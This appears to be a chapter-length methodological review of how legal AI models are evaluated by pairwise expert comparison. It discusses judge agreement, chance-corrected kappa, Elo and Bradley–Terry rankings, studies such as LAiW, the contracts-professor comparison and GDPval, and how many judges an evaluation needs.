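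Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular preferences in model judges on AlpacaEval, an automatic successor to the AlpacaFarm test. They examined four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as a judge were not transitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on the group, compared with 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge. This was partly because the judges tended to favour an answer for its position, but some of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular even when swapping the answers did not change them.

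Most of the problem disappeared when Xu and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results over all instructions. They found no case where one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o did equally well against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

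A gap of four points is small, but it can change the order of models that are close together. The researchers ranked 20 models 20 times, each time with a different model as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. That figure makes the rankings look less stable than they were, because a model that moved by a single place counts as having changed. In a legal evaluation, a narrow lead might disappear with a different reference, but a large gap probably wouldn't.

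Nobody can check LAiW's verdicts for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because its experts compared the models only with the reference and never with each other. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't help, because with a single opponent its strengths are just the win rates on another scale and give the same ranking. Hany and colleagues recognised this limit in their own study, which compared each of two clause-selection methods with the full-document method. One tied with it on 16 of 18 questions and the other on all 18, but they declined to rank the two because the judge had never compared the two methods' answers directly.

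### Comparing every model with every other

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single opponent by comparing all the models with each other and ranking them from the results. Xu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry method to rank their 20 models this way. They checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. After they corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the Spearman correlation was 0.964, compared with 0.950 for the usual ranking against a fixed opponent, so the many extra comparisons improved the correlation only modestly.

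Yu and Shao, in *Semantic Evaluation of Legal Essay Reasoning with Transfer-Learned LLMs*, used a small version of this design for essay questions from Taiwan's bar and judicial examinations. They started with a general model of 3 billion parameters and trained four further versions on exam questions and model answers, varying how long they trained each one and how many examples it processed at a time. Eight law students judged answers to ten questions. For each question, a student saw two random pairs of answers and chose the better answer in each pair, which gave 160 comparisons, none of which included the standard answer.

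The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each version began with 1,500 points. If A has S_A points and B has S_B, the system expects A to win with probability

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths of 10^(S/400). After each comparison, A's rating changes by 20 × (O_A − E_A), where O_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When two versions have equal ratings, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. The winner gains more the higher its opponent is rated relative to it.

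The best version had trained for 10 rounds on small batches of examples. The two versions that trained for 100 rounds ranked below the original model, probably because they had learned the training essays too closely. The students agreed moderately well (0.58 after correcting for chance). But five versions make ten pairs, so each pair was compared only about 16 times. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the comparisons. A comparison between two evenly rated versions moves each rating by about 10 points, so the last few verdicts can change the ranking. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all 160 results at once would have avoided this dependence on order.

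Comparing every pair of answers takes much more work as the number of models grows. If LAiW's experts had compared the six models and the reference with one another, they would have judged 21 pairs per question instead of six, and given 3,150 verdicts per task instead of 900. They would also have to compare each new model with all the earlier ones, while with a fixed reference they need to compare it only with the reference. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, much as chess tournaments do, and the resulting rankings were nearly as good.

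A tournament among models also does not measure them against professional standards. The winner in Taiwan wrote better essays than four other small models, but its Elo rating does not show whether it would pass the bar examination. Yu and Shao had standard answers by legal experts and could have entered them as a sixth contestant. The students would have had to make more comparisons, but the results would have both ranked the models and shown how far they were from an expert's answer.

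### When the law is unsettled

Whether graders treat the reference answer as a competing answer or as an answer key matters most when lawyers disagree about the law itself. If two courts have read a statute in opposite ways and no higher court has resolved the conflict, a good answer can defend either reading. If the key contains only one reading, graders who follow it will mark every answer that defends the other as wrong.

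Yu and Shao argue that several plausible answers can coexist in law, and that the lack of a definitive one before a court rules is an essential feature of legal debate. Yet in an earlier stage of the project, they had sixteen professors and students score answers from three other models out of ten, on the assumption that the standard answer deserved a ten. They also told the graders to avoid minority opinions. That instruction is reasonable when preparing for an examination, where candidates are usually safest with the mainstream view, but it makes for a poor test of a model that has to help a lawyer whose client can win only if the court adopts the minority view.

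When the reference is treated as an opponent, either side can win, but the judges' own opinions affect the result. Suppose a model and the reference defend opposite readings equally well, and each judge picks the answer whose conclusion she agrees with. If 70% of the judges favour the model's reading, the model wins 70% of the comparisons, though it would have won only 30% by defending the other reading just as well. These effects may cancel out over many questions, but not if the model consistently takes the mainstream view and the references don't. Yu and Shao defend majority judgement as a practical guide to which legal arguments are plausible. Their defence works better for deciding whether an argument is respectable than for choosing the better of two respectable ones.

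A model might also avoid the problem by not taking a side. The untrained version in the Taiwanese study often wrote that the outcome would depend on the court's judgement in the individual case. This is a weakness in an examination, where candidates have to take a position. A client might find the same caution useful if the law is uncertain, provided the answer also explains what the courts are likely to consider.

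For each unsettled question, evaluators can commission two references, one for each side, and compare the model's answer with the one that reaches the same conclusion. This separates the quality of an argument from the popularity of its conclusion, but it doubles the cost of writing references for those questions. A cheaper method is to ask judges which conclusion they favour before they see the answers, and then report separate win rates for the answers they agreed with and those they didn't.

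## What happens when the reference is a colleague's work?

LAiW's court passages were written for the parties to a case, and its consultation references had passed through ChatGPT, so neither shows how a model compares with a lawyer answering the same question for the same reader. Salinas and colleagues made that comparison in contract law. They had professors write the reference answers, then judge one another's answers against those of two models.

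### How the professors' study worked

The researchers invited all sixty professors who had taught first-year contracts from one casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen, from fourteen American law schools, agreed and completed every stage. Each first submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, with short answers. The researchers picked forty of the questions, ten in each of four categories.

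| Category | What the question calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case or code | Summary of a case or statute | What happened in *Ever-Tite Roofing v. Green*? |
| Doctrine | Explanation of a legal concept | When is an offer irrevocable? |
| Hypothetical | Application of the law to new facts | A man promises $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz, then shouts that he revokes the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Can the winner claim the prize? |
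| Policy | Reasons for a rule | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? |

Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written. The instructions were to spend at most three minutes on each answer, avoid research if possible, and admit any uncertainty. Professors could tick a box if they didn't teach the topic or had needed to look something up. They did so for 14 of the 153 answers, and excluding these barely changed the results.

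The two models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's best at the time, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on Gemini and retrieves passages from documents the user supplies. Here, the document was the casebook. The researchers told both to answer as a contracts professor would in office hours, in 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. They took this range from the answers professors submitted with their own questions. Without a limit, the models might have written much longer answers, which would have made them easy to recognise.

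In August 2025 the professors made 2,918 comparisons, most between a model's answer and a professor's and the rest between the two models' answers. They gave an overall judgement each time, under instructions that mentioned clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. In trial runs a comparison took about 45 seconds. The professors could also flag either or both answers as bad enough to harm a student's learning.

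### The results

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.75%. Every judge preferred the models overall, though one did so in only 56% of comparisons. Gemini's win rate varied little by type of question, from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on cases and code, so its advantage didn't come only from remembering the law better than a professor who had no time to look it up.

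The professors differed from one another far more than the two models did. The strongest professor won 51% of comparisons with the models and the weakest won 3%, although all sixteen were specialists answering under the same conditions. If the researchers had recruited only people like the strongest professor, they would have reported that models and professors were about equally good.

NotebookLM won only about 40% of its direct comparisons with Gemini, and only 42% even on questions that professors had labelled as answerable from the casebook. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already have learned the doctrine in training, or that being given whole chapters of the casebook made it harder for NotebookLM to pick out the relevant passages.

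The harm flags measure something a win rate does not, since a model could win three quarters of its comparisons and still give dangerous answers in the rest. For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of judges who had flagged it, then averaged these shares. The average was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors. The professors again varied widely, from 1.00% to 39.75%, so those with the lowest rates did better than either model.

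These rates measure what judges noticed. Reading two 90-word answers takes most of 45 seconds, which leaves little time to check a doubtful statement of law. Judges could have missed errors by both models and professors, but they would have missed more of the models' errors if the models wrote more confidently.

### Did the professors share a standard?

When three quarters of all votes go to the models, two judges will often agree simply because both tend to prefer the models' answers. To find out whether the professors agreed more than that, Salinas and colleagues calculated how often two judges chose the same answer in comparisons between Gemini and a professor that at least two judges had seen. The average agreement rate was about 0.77 for policy questions, 0.68 for cases and code, and 0.65 for both doctrine and hypotheticals.

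They compare these figures with the lowest agreement that the model's win rate allows. Suppose two judges read the same 100 pairs of answers, and each prefers the model's answer in 76 pairs and the professor's in 24. The judges agree least if they never both prefer the professor's answer on the same pair. They then disagree on 48 pairs and agree on 52, so the minimum agreement is 0.52. For a win rate of p, the minimum is |1 − 2p|.

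Salinas and colleagues took the observed agreement as evidence of a shared professional standard because it was generally well above the minimum. But two judges would reach the minimum only if they never both chose the professor's answer. A fairer benchmark is the agreement expected from judges who vote independently, which is about 0.63. Such judges would both choose the model's answer about 58 times in 100 and the professor's about 6 times.

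Another problem is that the researchers calculated the minimum separately for each pair of answers, from the votes on that pair. The table shows what happens when four judges vote.

| Votes for the model and the professor | Share of two-judge combinations that agree | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Agreement can never fall below a minimum calculated in this way, and it rises above that minimum only when at least two judges vote each way. The two numbers are therefore always the same with two or three judges, and with four they differ only when the judges split evenly. A gap is a sign that the judges disagreed about some answers, and it would appear even if they had no common standard.

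Agreement on policy questions is still clearly above the 0.63 expected by chance. Chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is roughly 0.4 for policy and between 0.05 and 0.15 for the other three categories. Oddly, professors agreed most on the questions with the least settled answers. Perhaps the human answers varied more in quality there, since someone with three minutes may think of only one of several reasons for a rule.

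Another analysis is more convincing. For each judge, the researchers rated the other professors as writers using every vote except that judge's own. Judges were more likely to prefer a professor's answer to a model's when the other judges rated that professor highly. So the professors agreed to some extent on which colleagues wrote good answers, even if they often disagreed about particular ones. Those who wrote the strongest answers did not judge the models' answers noticeably more harshly, although sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

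### Style or substance?

Professors might have preferred the models' answers because of how they were written. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer by computer: length, structure, clarity, confidence of tone, nuance of reasoning, references to legal authority, and pedagogical support. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how a difference in each feature changes the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other.

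| Feature | Coefficient | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | 0.634 | Yes |
| Pedagogical support | −0.371 | Yes |
| Clarity | −0.262 | Yes |
| Confidence of tone | 0.060 | No |
| Legal references | −0.058 | No |
| Nuance of reasoning | 0.018 | No |
| Structure | −0.006 | No |

A length advantage of one standard deviation multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.9. Length mattered even though the models had a word limit. That limit was based on the answers professors had submitted with their questions, but the models' answers were compared with ones professors wrote later, in about three minutes each.

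The researchers used the regression to predict the models' win rate from these features alone. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and found that the models consistently won more often than predicted. The difference was largest in the group where the features favoured the models least. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the features explain only part of the models' advantage and that the content of the answers plausibly explains some of the rest.

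That reading is reasonable, but the features are crude. The clarity score is the Flesch formula, which gives higher scores for short words and short sentences, so an answer that uses the correct legal term can score worse than one that avoids it. Pedagogical support is partly a count of question marks. None of the features measures whether an answer is right, so an answer that says the Alcatraz swimmer can claim the prize could score the same as one that says the swimmer can't.

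The researchers also acknowledge that the estimates are not causal. If longer answers also tended to have better legal content, the regression would attribute some of the benefit of that content to length. The regression could also understate the effect of style, because the unexplained part of the models' lead includes any aspect of style that the seven features miss, such as an even tone or a well-written opening sentence. The researchers propose randomizing the style of answers in future work, which would separate the effects of style and legal content much better than a regression can.

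### How much can a three-minute answer show?

The professors' answers were quick replies, as the researchers intended, like those professors give students after class without looking anything up. For that purpose the result is strong. When a student asks a short question about first-year contract law, contracts professors would usually rather give a good 2025 model's reply than a colleague's quick one. Salinas and colleagues used a model judge to extend the ranking to newer systems, all of which also beat the professors on average.

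With an hour and a library, the law professors would presumably have written better answers, and the models' win rate would have dropped below 75%, so that figure doesn't compare the models with professors at their best. Nobody has measured how much it would have dropped. The researchers could have found out with little effort by asking a few of the professors to revise their answers without time pressure and adding the revised versions to the comparisons.

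The participants were also volunteers. Of the sixteen, 38% taught at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of the sixty invited, and 94% had tenure, compared with 83%. Professors who are curious about AI may have been more willing to take part, which could favour the models, although blinding limits how much their curiosity can affect the verdicts. If professors at leading schools write better answers, however, the selection would have made it harder for the models to win. The paper also lists sixteen law professors from fourteen universities among its authors, so the participants, including the three who wrote the casebook, were probably co-authors. That would give them an interest in the study, but no obvious reason to want the models to win.

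The larger limitation is that the judges chose the answer they would rather give, and no student read any of the answers, so the win rates don't measure learning. Teachers sometimes answer a question with another question so that the student works out the rest, and the negative coefficient for pedagogical support may mean that judges rejected such answers. Rejecting them may be right for a student who wants a quick clarification but wrong for one who needs practice in reasoning. Salinas and colleagues say their results don't prove any improvement in student outcomes, and they recommend randomized trials in real courses.

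### Comparing finished work

OpenAI used a much more demanding kind of reference in *GDPval*, whose tasks come from 44 occupations, including law. The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company deliberately recruited lawyers from different practice areas and firms of different sizes. Each professional turned a piece of real work into a request, often with files attached, and supplied a finished product, such as a legal brief, as the reference answer. These products took about seven hours to complete on average.

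Other professionals from the same occupation did the grading. They read the request and files, then ranked the unlabelled products and marked the model's as better than the human's, as good, or worse. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, so a model received nine verdicts per task. (OpenAI also built an automatic grader but still recommends human experts.)

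| | Professors' study | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Short reply to a student | Finished professional work |
| Time to write it | About 3 minutes | About 7 hours on average |
| Time to compare two answers | About 45 seconds | Over an hour |
| Ties | Forbidden | Allowed, and counted with wins in the headline figure |
| Legal questions or tasks graded | 40 | 5 |

The last row is the main obstacle to comparing models with lawyers. OpenAI published the results for lawyers as one entry in a chart of all 44 occupations, and the set that experts graded contains only five tasks per occupation. A model's result for lawyers is based on nine verdicts on each of those five tasks, or 45 in total. Near a 50% win rate, the standard error would be about 7 points if all 45 verdicts were independent, and about 22 points if the nine verdicts on each task always agreed. The true standard error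 lies somewhere between, so even a large difference between two models on the legal tasks could be due to which five tasks OpenAI included.

The results for all occupations together are more reliable, and some of them bear on legal work. Models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. This fits the contrast with the professors' study. Models easily beat the three-minute answers in that study, while Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in OpenAI's first round, won or tied just under half the time. But the two studies also differ in their models, subjects and treatment of ties, so task length can't explain the whole difference in results.

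Win rates also varied with file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text and 46% on PDFs. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so the gap isn't due to layout alone. Still, the graders' comments in *GDPval* often concerned formatting, and a lawyer comparing two memos may favor the one that looks more professional.

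OpenAI's researchers also had new experts rate how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to the human professional. Most often, the experts found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including about 3% catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, they thought the model's work was the better of the two. A law firm would care a great deal about the catastrophic 3%, since one disastrous filing can cost it more than it saves on many mediocre ones.

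Models improved quickly on this test. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these results for all occupations combined.

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 47.6% on the same measure seven months earlier. All these figures count ties as wins, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, also plots the win rate without ties. The announcement doesn't give separate results for lawyers, and an average over 44 occupations, from pharmacists to film editors, is a poor guide to any one of them.

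The tasks are also tidier than legal practice. A model gets all the relevant files and one attempt. OpenAI notes that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right response, and then revise it after the client's comments. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts and left out some context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that graders may differ in how much weight they give to accuracy, appearance and usability. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement.

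### Lawyers as a baseline instead of an opponent

Other studies have collected lawyers' answers without asking experts to choose between them and a model's. The best known are by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, which in February 2025 compared legal AI products with a control group of lawyers on seven kinds of task, including answering questions about documents. Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the products often matched or beat the lawyers and were much faster. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers came from Cognia Law, a legal services company, and that an automatic system did the blind assessment.

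A second study that year concerned legal research. Three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of practising lawyers answered the same questions, and Vals AI scored every answer on accuracy (50% of the score), the quality of the cited sources (40%) and suitability for a client or colleague (10%). Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI systems led the lawyers by an average of seven points across 210 questions. Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* reports that the lawyers still did better on questions that needed a more nuanced treatment.

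A seven-point lead in average score doesn't determine the win rate. If a model scored seven points higher than the lawyers on every question, it would win every comparison. If it scored 70 points higher on a tenth of the questions and one point lower on the rest, its average lead would be about six points, but it would lose nine comparisons out of ten. The Vals AI results support the view that AI systems can match lawyers on well-defined research questions, but they don't show which answer a lawyer would choose.

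LegalQA is even further from an expert comparison, because legal experts wrote its reference answers but did not compare them with the models' answers. Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024), in *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, took real questions from an online legal advice forum and had law professors and law students answer them under Canadian law. GPT-4 then checked whether each model's answer contradicted the expert's on a matter of fact. The forum's users did not all have to live in Canada, so a model that correctly applied the law where the user lived could still contradict the reference answer and be marked down.

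## How reliable are the verdicts of a few legal experts?

LAiW's win rates average the verdicts of three graduate students, who disagreed about whether the models did well on court reasoning. Judge C preferred the models' text to the court's in 206 of 300 comparisons, while judge B did so in 70. Five of the six models would have beaten the court more often than not if C had been the only judge, but none would have won more than 34% of the time under B alone.

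### What each judge decided

Dai and colleagues published a separate win rate for each judge.

| Model | Court reasoning: A | B | C | Consultation: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 22% | 58% | 98% | 88% | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 22% | 18% | 66% | 82% | 90% | 66% |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 74% | 26% | 94% | 40% | 72% | 40% |
| HanFei | 58% | 34% | 86% | 34% | 38% | 26% |
| LexiLaw | 18% | 28% | 48% | 22% | 26% | 24% |
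| Lawyer-LLaMA | 18% | 12% | 60% | 46% | 74% | 32% |

The win rates only partly support the paper's conclusion that legal experts broadly recognise the same legal logic but still vary as individuals. The paper bases this on experts A and B having similar win rates while expert C's differed. But on court reasoning, A preferred Fuzi-Mingcha on 37 of the 50 questions and B on 13, and on consultation, A's rates are closer to C's than to B's.

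C was the most favourable to the models on court reasoning but the least favourable on consultation, with 128 wins out of 300, so general leniency doesn't explain C's verdicts. B was the strictest on court reasoning and the most generous on consultation, with 194 wins. Perhaps C found the courts' passages thin and B respected them as the work of a court, but the judges recorded only ones and zeros, so their reasons are unknown.

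Judges who differ only in strictness should still rank the models in the same order. The three judges' rankings nearly matched on consultation, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 for each pair. On court reasoning, the correlation was 0.78 for A and C, 0.43 for A and B, and only 0.14 for B and C. B ranked LexiLaw second, while C ranked it last. But all three judges had HanFei and Fuzi-Mingcha among their top three, so the high rankings of these two small legal models don't depend on one person's taste.

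### Agreement beyond chance

Dai and colleagues also reported an agreement score for each model, ranging from 0.52 to 0.63 for court reasoning and from 0.52 to 0.80 for consultation. They don't define the score, but it is probably the average raw agreement over the three pairs of judges. For a single question, that average is 1 if all three judges agree and 1/3 if one dissents. All twelve published scores are possible values of this average over 50 questions.

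As with the law professors, some of this agreement would arise by chance. On court reasoning, A preferred GPT-4 in 34% of comparisons and B did so in 22%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would choose GPT-4 on 0.34 × 0.22 = 7% of questions and both would choose the court on 0.66 × 0.78 = 51%, so they would agree on about 59%. The same calculation gives 47% for A and C and 46% for B and C. The average of the three is about 51%, compared with the reported agreement of 57%.

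Chance-corrected agreement, usually called kappa, expresses the difference as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.57 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.13.

The judges were therefore about an eighth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The next table repeats the calculation for every model. Dai and colleagues did not publish the chance and corrected figures, which are calculated here from their published rates and scores, assuming that the agreement score is the average over pairs of judges.

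| Model | Court reasoning: raw | Chance | Corrected | Consultation: raw | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| HanFei | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| LexiLaw | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

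With 50 questions, each corrected figure has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be meaningful. But five of the six court-reasoning figures are above zero, which suggests that the judges shared at least a weak standard. Their level of inconsistency was not unusual. The American contracts professors did about as well on three of their four kinds of question, and a single crowdworker in AlpacaFarm matched the majority verdict only 66% of the time.

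Dai and colleagues give much the same explanation for the lower agreement on court reasoning as for the difference in win rates. Each expert judges a court's reasoning by their own legal logic, which varies with legal background, while fluency in a consultation reply is easier to judge.

Correcting for chance weakens this argument. Average raw agreement was 0.56 on court reasoning and 0.68 on consultation, a gap of 12 points. But chance agreement was also about 8 points higher on consultation, because the judges' rates there were closer together and often further from 50%. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the corrected figures are about the same on both tasks. Most of the remaining gap comes from HanFei and LexiLaw, the two weakest models on consultation, and may exist because the judges found it easy to agree on bad replies.

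However, the three judges ranked the models almost identically on consultation, which supports the view that this task was easier to judge. Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Judge A preferred GPT-4's reply on 49 of the 50 consultation questions, which left at most one loss for the other judges to agree on.

The three judges had low agreement on Fuzi-Mingcha's court reasoning, but they may have largely agreed on which of its passages were better than others and differed on how good a passage had to be to beat the court's. B preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's reasoning 13 times and C 47 times, so those two disagreed on at least 34 of the 50 questions. The three judges' totals allow unanimity on at most 16 questions. The agreement score implies that they were unanimous on 14, compared with about 10 expected by chance. There is less sign of this for GPT-4, where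 they were unanimous on 18 questions out of a possible 32.

### How far can three judges speak for others?

A win rate from a small panel is uncertain because different questions or different judges might have given a different result. One of these uncertainties can be much larger than the other.

With one judge and 50 questions, GPT-4's win rate of 38% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 50)). This is how much the rate might change if the same judge, applying the same standard, assessed answers to another 50 questions of the same kind.

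To generalise to other experts, we have to treat the judges as a sample. Their rates for GPT-4 were 34%, 22% and 58%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 10.6 points. With only three judges, the standard deviation is itself so uncertain that a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of the usual 2:

0.38 ± 4.30 × 0.183 / √3 = 0.38 ± 0.46.

A win rate cannot be negative, so the interval runs from 0% to 84%. For Fuzi-Mingcha the margin is 87 points, so its interval covers every possible win rate. These averages are almost no help in estimating how often criminal lawyers in general would prefer either model to a court.

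Comparing the models within each judge is somewhat more reliable, because a judge's attitude to the court affects both models. On court reasoning, Fuzi-Mingcha led GPT-4 by 40 points with judge A, 4 with B and 36 with C. On consultation, GPT-4 led by 58, 16 and 28 points. All three judges therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders on the two tasks. The size of the leads is very uncertain, but their direction is more believable than either model's win rate.

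Calculating the margin from three judges' rates can also make the uncertainty look too small. The judges gave LexiLaw win rates of 22%, 26% and 24% on consultation, which yields a margin of 5 points. But all three read the same 50 questions, and a different set could easily have moved all three rates in the same direction. A proper interval has to account for variation in both judges and questions.

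### Resampling judges and questions

One way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the win rate is the bootstrap, which uses the existing sample of cases as a stand-in for the population. The evaluator draws a new sample from it with replacement, so some cases can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the win rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates is the interval.

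Each judge gives many verdicts, so resampling must account for this grouping. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) describes two ways to resample texts written by a group of people. The clustered bootstrap draws people and keeps all the texts of each person drawn. The hierarchical bootstrap draws people and then draws again from each person's texts, which usually gives wider intervals because it reflects variation in both people and texts. In a legal evaluation, these methods would resample judges and their verdicts instead of writers and their texts.

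LAiW needs one more adjustment because its judges all assessed the same questions. If the evaluator redraws questions separately for each judge, a hard question can drop out of one judge's sample but stay in another's, so the effect of hard questions partly averages out. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that the two-stage method behind its own intervals is not a full crossed resample over shared cases. In a crossed resample for LAiW, the evaluator would draw three judges and one set of 50 questions, then use those judges' verdicts on those questions.

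Redrawing judges separately for each question would be a worse mistake. *LongEval* (2023), a study of human ratings of long summaries, resamples annotators this way to capture the differences between them. For GPT-4's court reasoning, the method would give a margin of only about 6 points. Because it draws new judges for every question, C's consistent generosity and B's consistent strictness cancel out within each sample, but a real panel of people like C would favour the models on all 50 questions.

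No kind of resampling can make up for having only three judges. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three judges from three with replacement. One is B three times and another is C three times, so each happens 3.7% of the time, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. If the evaluator resamples only the judges, GPT-4's interval therefore runs from 22% to 58%, the same range as the original rates. The bootstrap cannot produce a judge stricter than B or more generous than C, though such people surely exist.

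### More judges or more questions?

For J judges who all answer the same Q questions, the variance of the win rate (the square of its standard error) is roughly

V = a/J + b/Q + c/(J × Q).

Here a measures how much judges differ in their overall rates, b measures how much questions differ in how easily the model wins them, and c covers everything else, including mistakes and one judge's particular reaction to one answer. The published figures for GPT-4's court reasoning give values of about 0.03 for a, 0.03 for b and 0.18 for c. Estimates from three judges are very rough, but good enough to compare designs.

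| Design | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, the same 50 questions (LAiW) | 150 | 11 points |
| 3 judges, the same 500 questions | 1,500 | 10 points |
| 30 judges, the same 50 questions | 1,500 | 4 points |
| 30 judges, 5 different questions each | 150 | 5 points |

Using ten times as many questions would barely reduce the standard error, because the differences between the three judges would remain, whereas using ten times as many judges would cut it by more than half. The last design, in which 30 lawyers each judge five questions, does nearly as well with no more verdicts than LAiW collected, although 30 willing lawyers may be harder to find than three graduate students.

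Research on other kinds of rating supports both halves of this advice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that evaluations need more raters once the analysis tracks each rater's behaviour from item to item. For one measure on a set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same budget, rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. The findings are compatible because an evaluator can recruit many judges without having several of them read the same answer.

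But if no two judges see the same pair, nobody can tell how much they agree. A sensible compromise would be for every judge to assess the same small set, perhaps ten pairs, and to divide the remaining assessments among as many questions as possible.

### What law examiners do with the same script

Researchers in legal education have studied expert disagreement for much longer than those in AI evaluation. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) had contracts professors at 16 American law schools grade the same 80 exam answers on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 when graders don't agree at all and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.58. The average of all 16 grades was much more reliable, at 0.96.

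The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two numbers. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.58, the combined grades of three professors would have a reliability of about 0.81. If we treat LAiW's corrected agreement of about 0.11 on court reasoning as the same kind of figure, three judges would reach only 0.27, and it would take about 32 to reach 0.80. The comparison is a little unfair to LAiW because the eighty students' answers probably ranged from very good to very bad, and a five-point grade carries more information than a verdict of better or not.

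A German experiment shows what such figures mean for a single answer. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking a different mark"), asked 23 people to mark student answers to a practice exam in administrative law. Nearly all had started or finished a doctorate in law or had earned high marks in a state examination. Each marked ten of the 15 scripts, with a suggested solution available, so 15 or 16 people marked each script on the German scale from 0 to 18.

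The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. One script received marks from 4 to 14 and another from 2 to 11. Four scripts had average marks below the 4 points needed to pass, but 44% of their individual marks were passes. Hufeld estimates that only 42% of marks for a typical script would fall within one point of its average.

Yet the intraclass correlations in this experiment were 0.50, 0.62 and 0.86 for three sets of scripts, on the whole no worse than in the American study. Klein and Hart described their professors as agreeing highly, while Hufeld found very little objectivity. They could draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers because they asked different questions. Averaging the marks of many examiners ranks students well, but when only one examiner marks a script, the student's mark depends heavily on who that examiner is. A benchmark that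 reports only an average over its experts depends less on any one of them, as long as it has many experts.

Hufeld published every mark, so we can see how his markers would have voted in pairwise comparisons. The table covers three pairs of scripts that the same 16 people marked.

| Difference between average marks | Gave the script with the better average a higher mark | Gave equal marks | Gave it a lower mark |
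|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 points | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 points | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 points | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Agreement therefore depends on the answers as well as the judges. The same people were unanimous about one pair and evenly split over another. Low agreement in a legal evaluation may mean that the judges are unreliable or that the model's answers are about as good as the references. As models' answers approach the quality of the references, experts will probably agree less often, even if they judge just as carefully.

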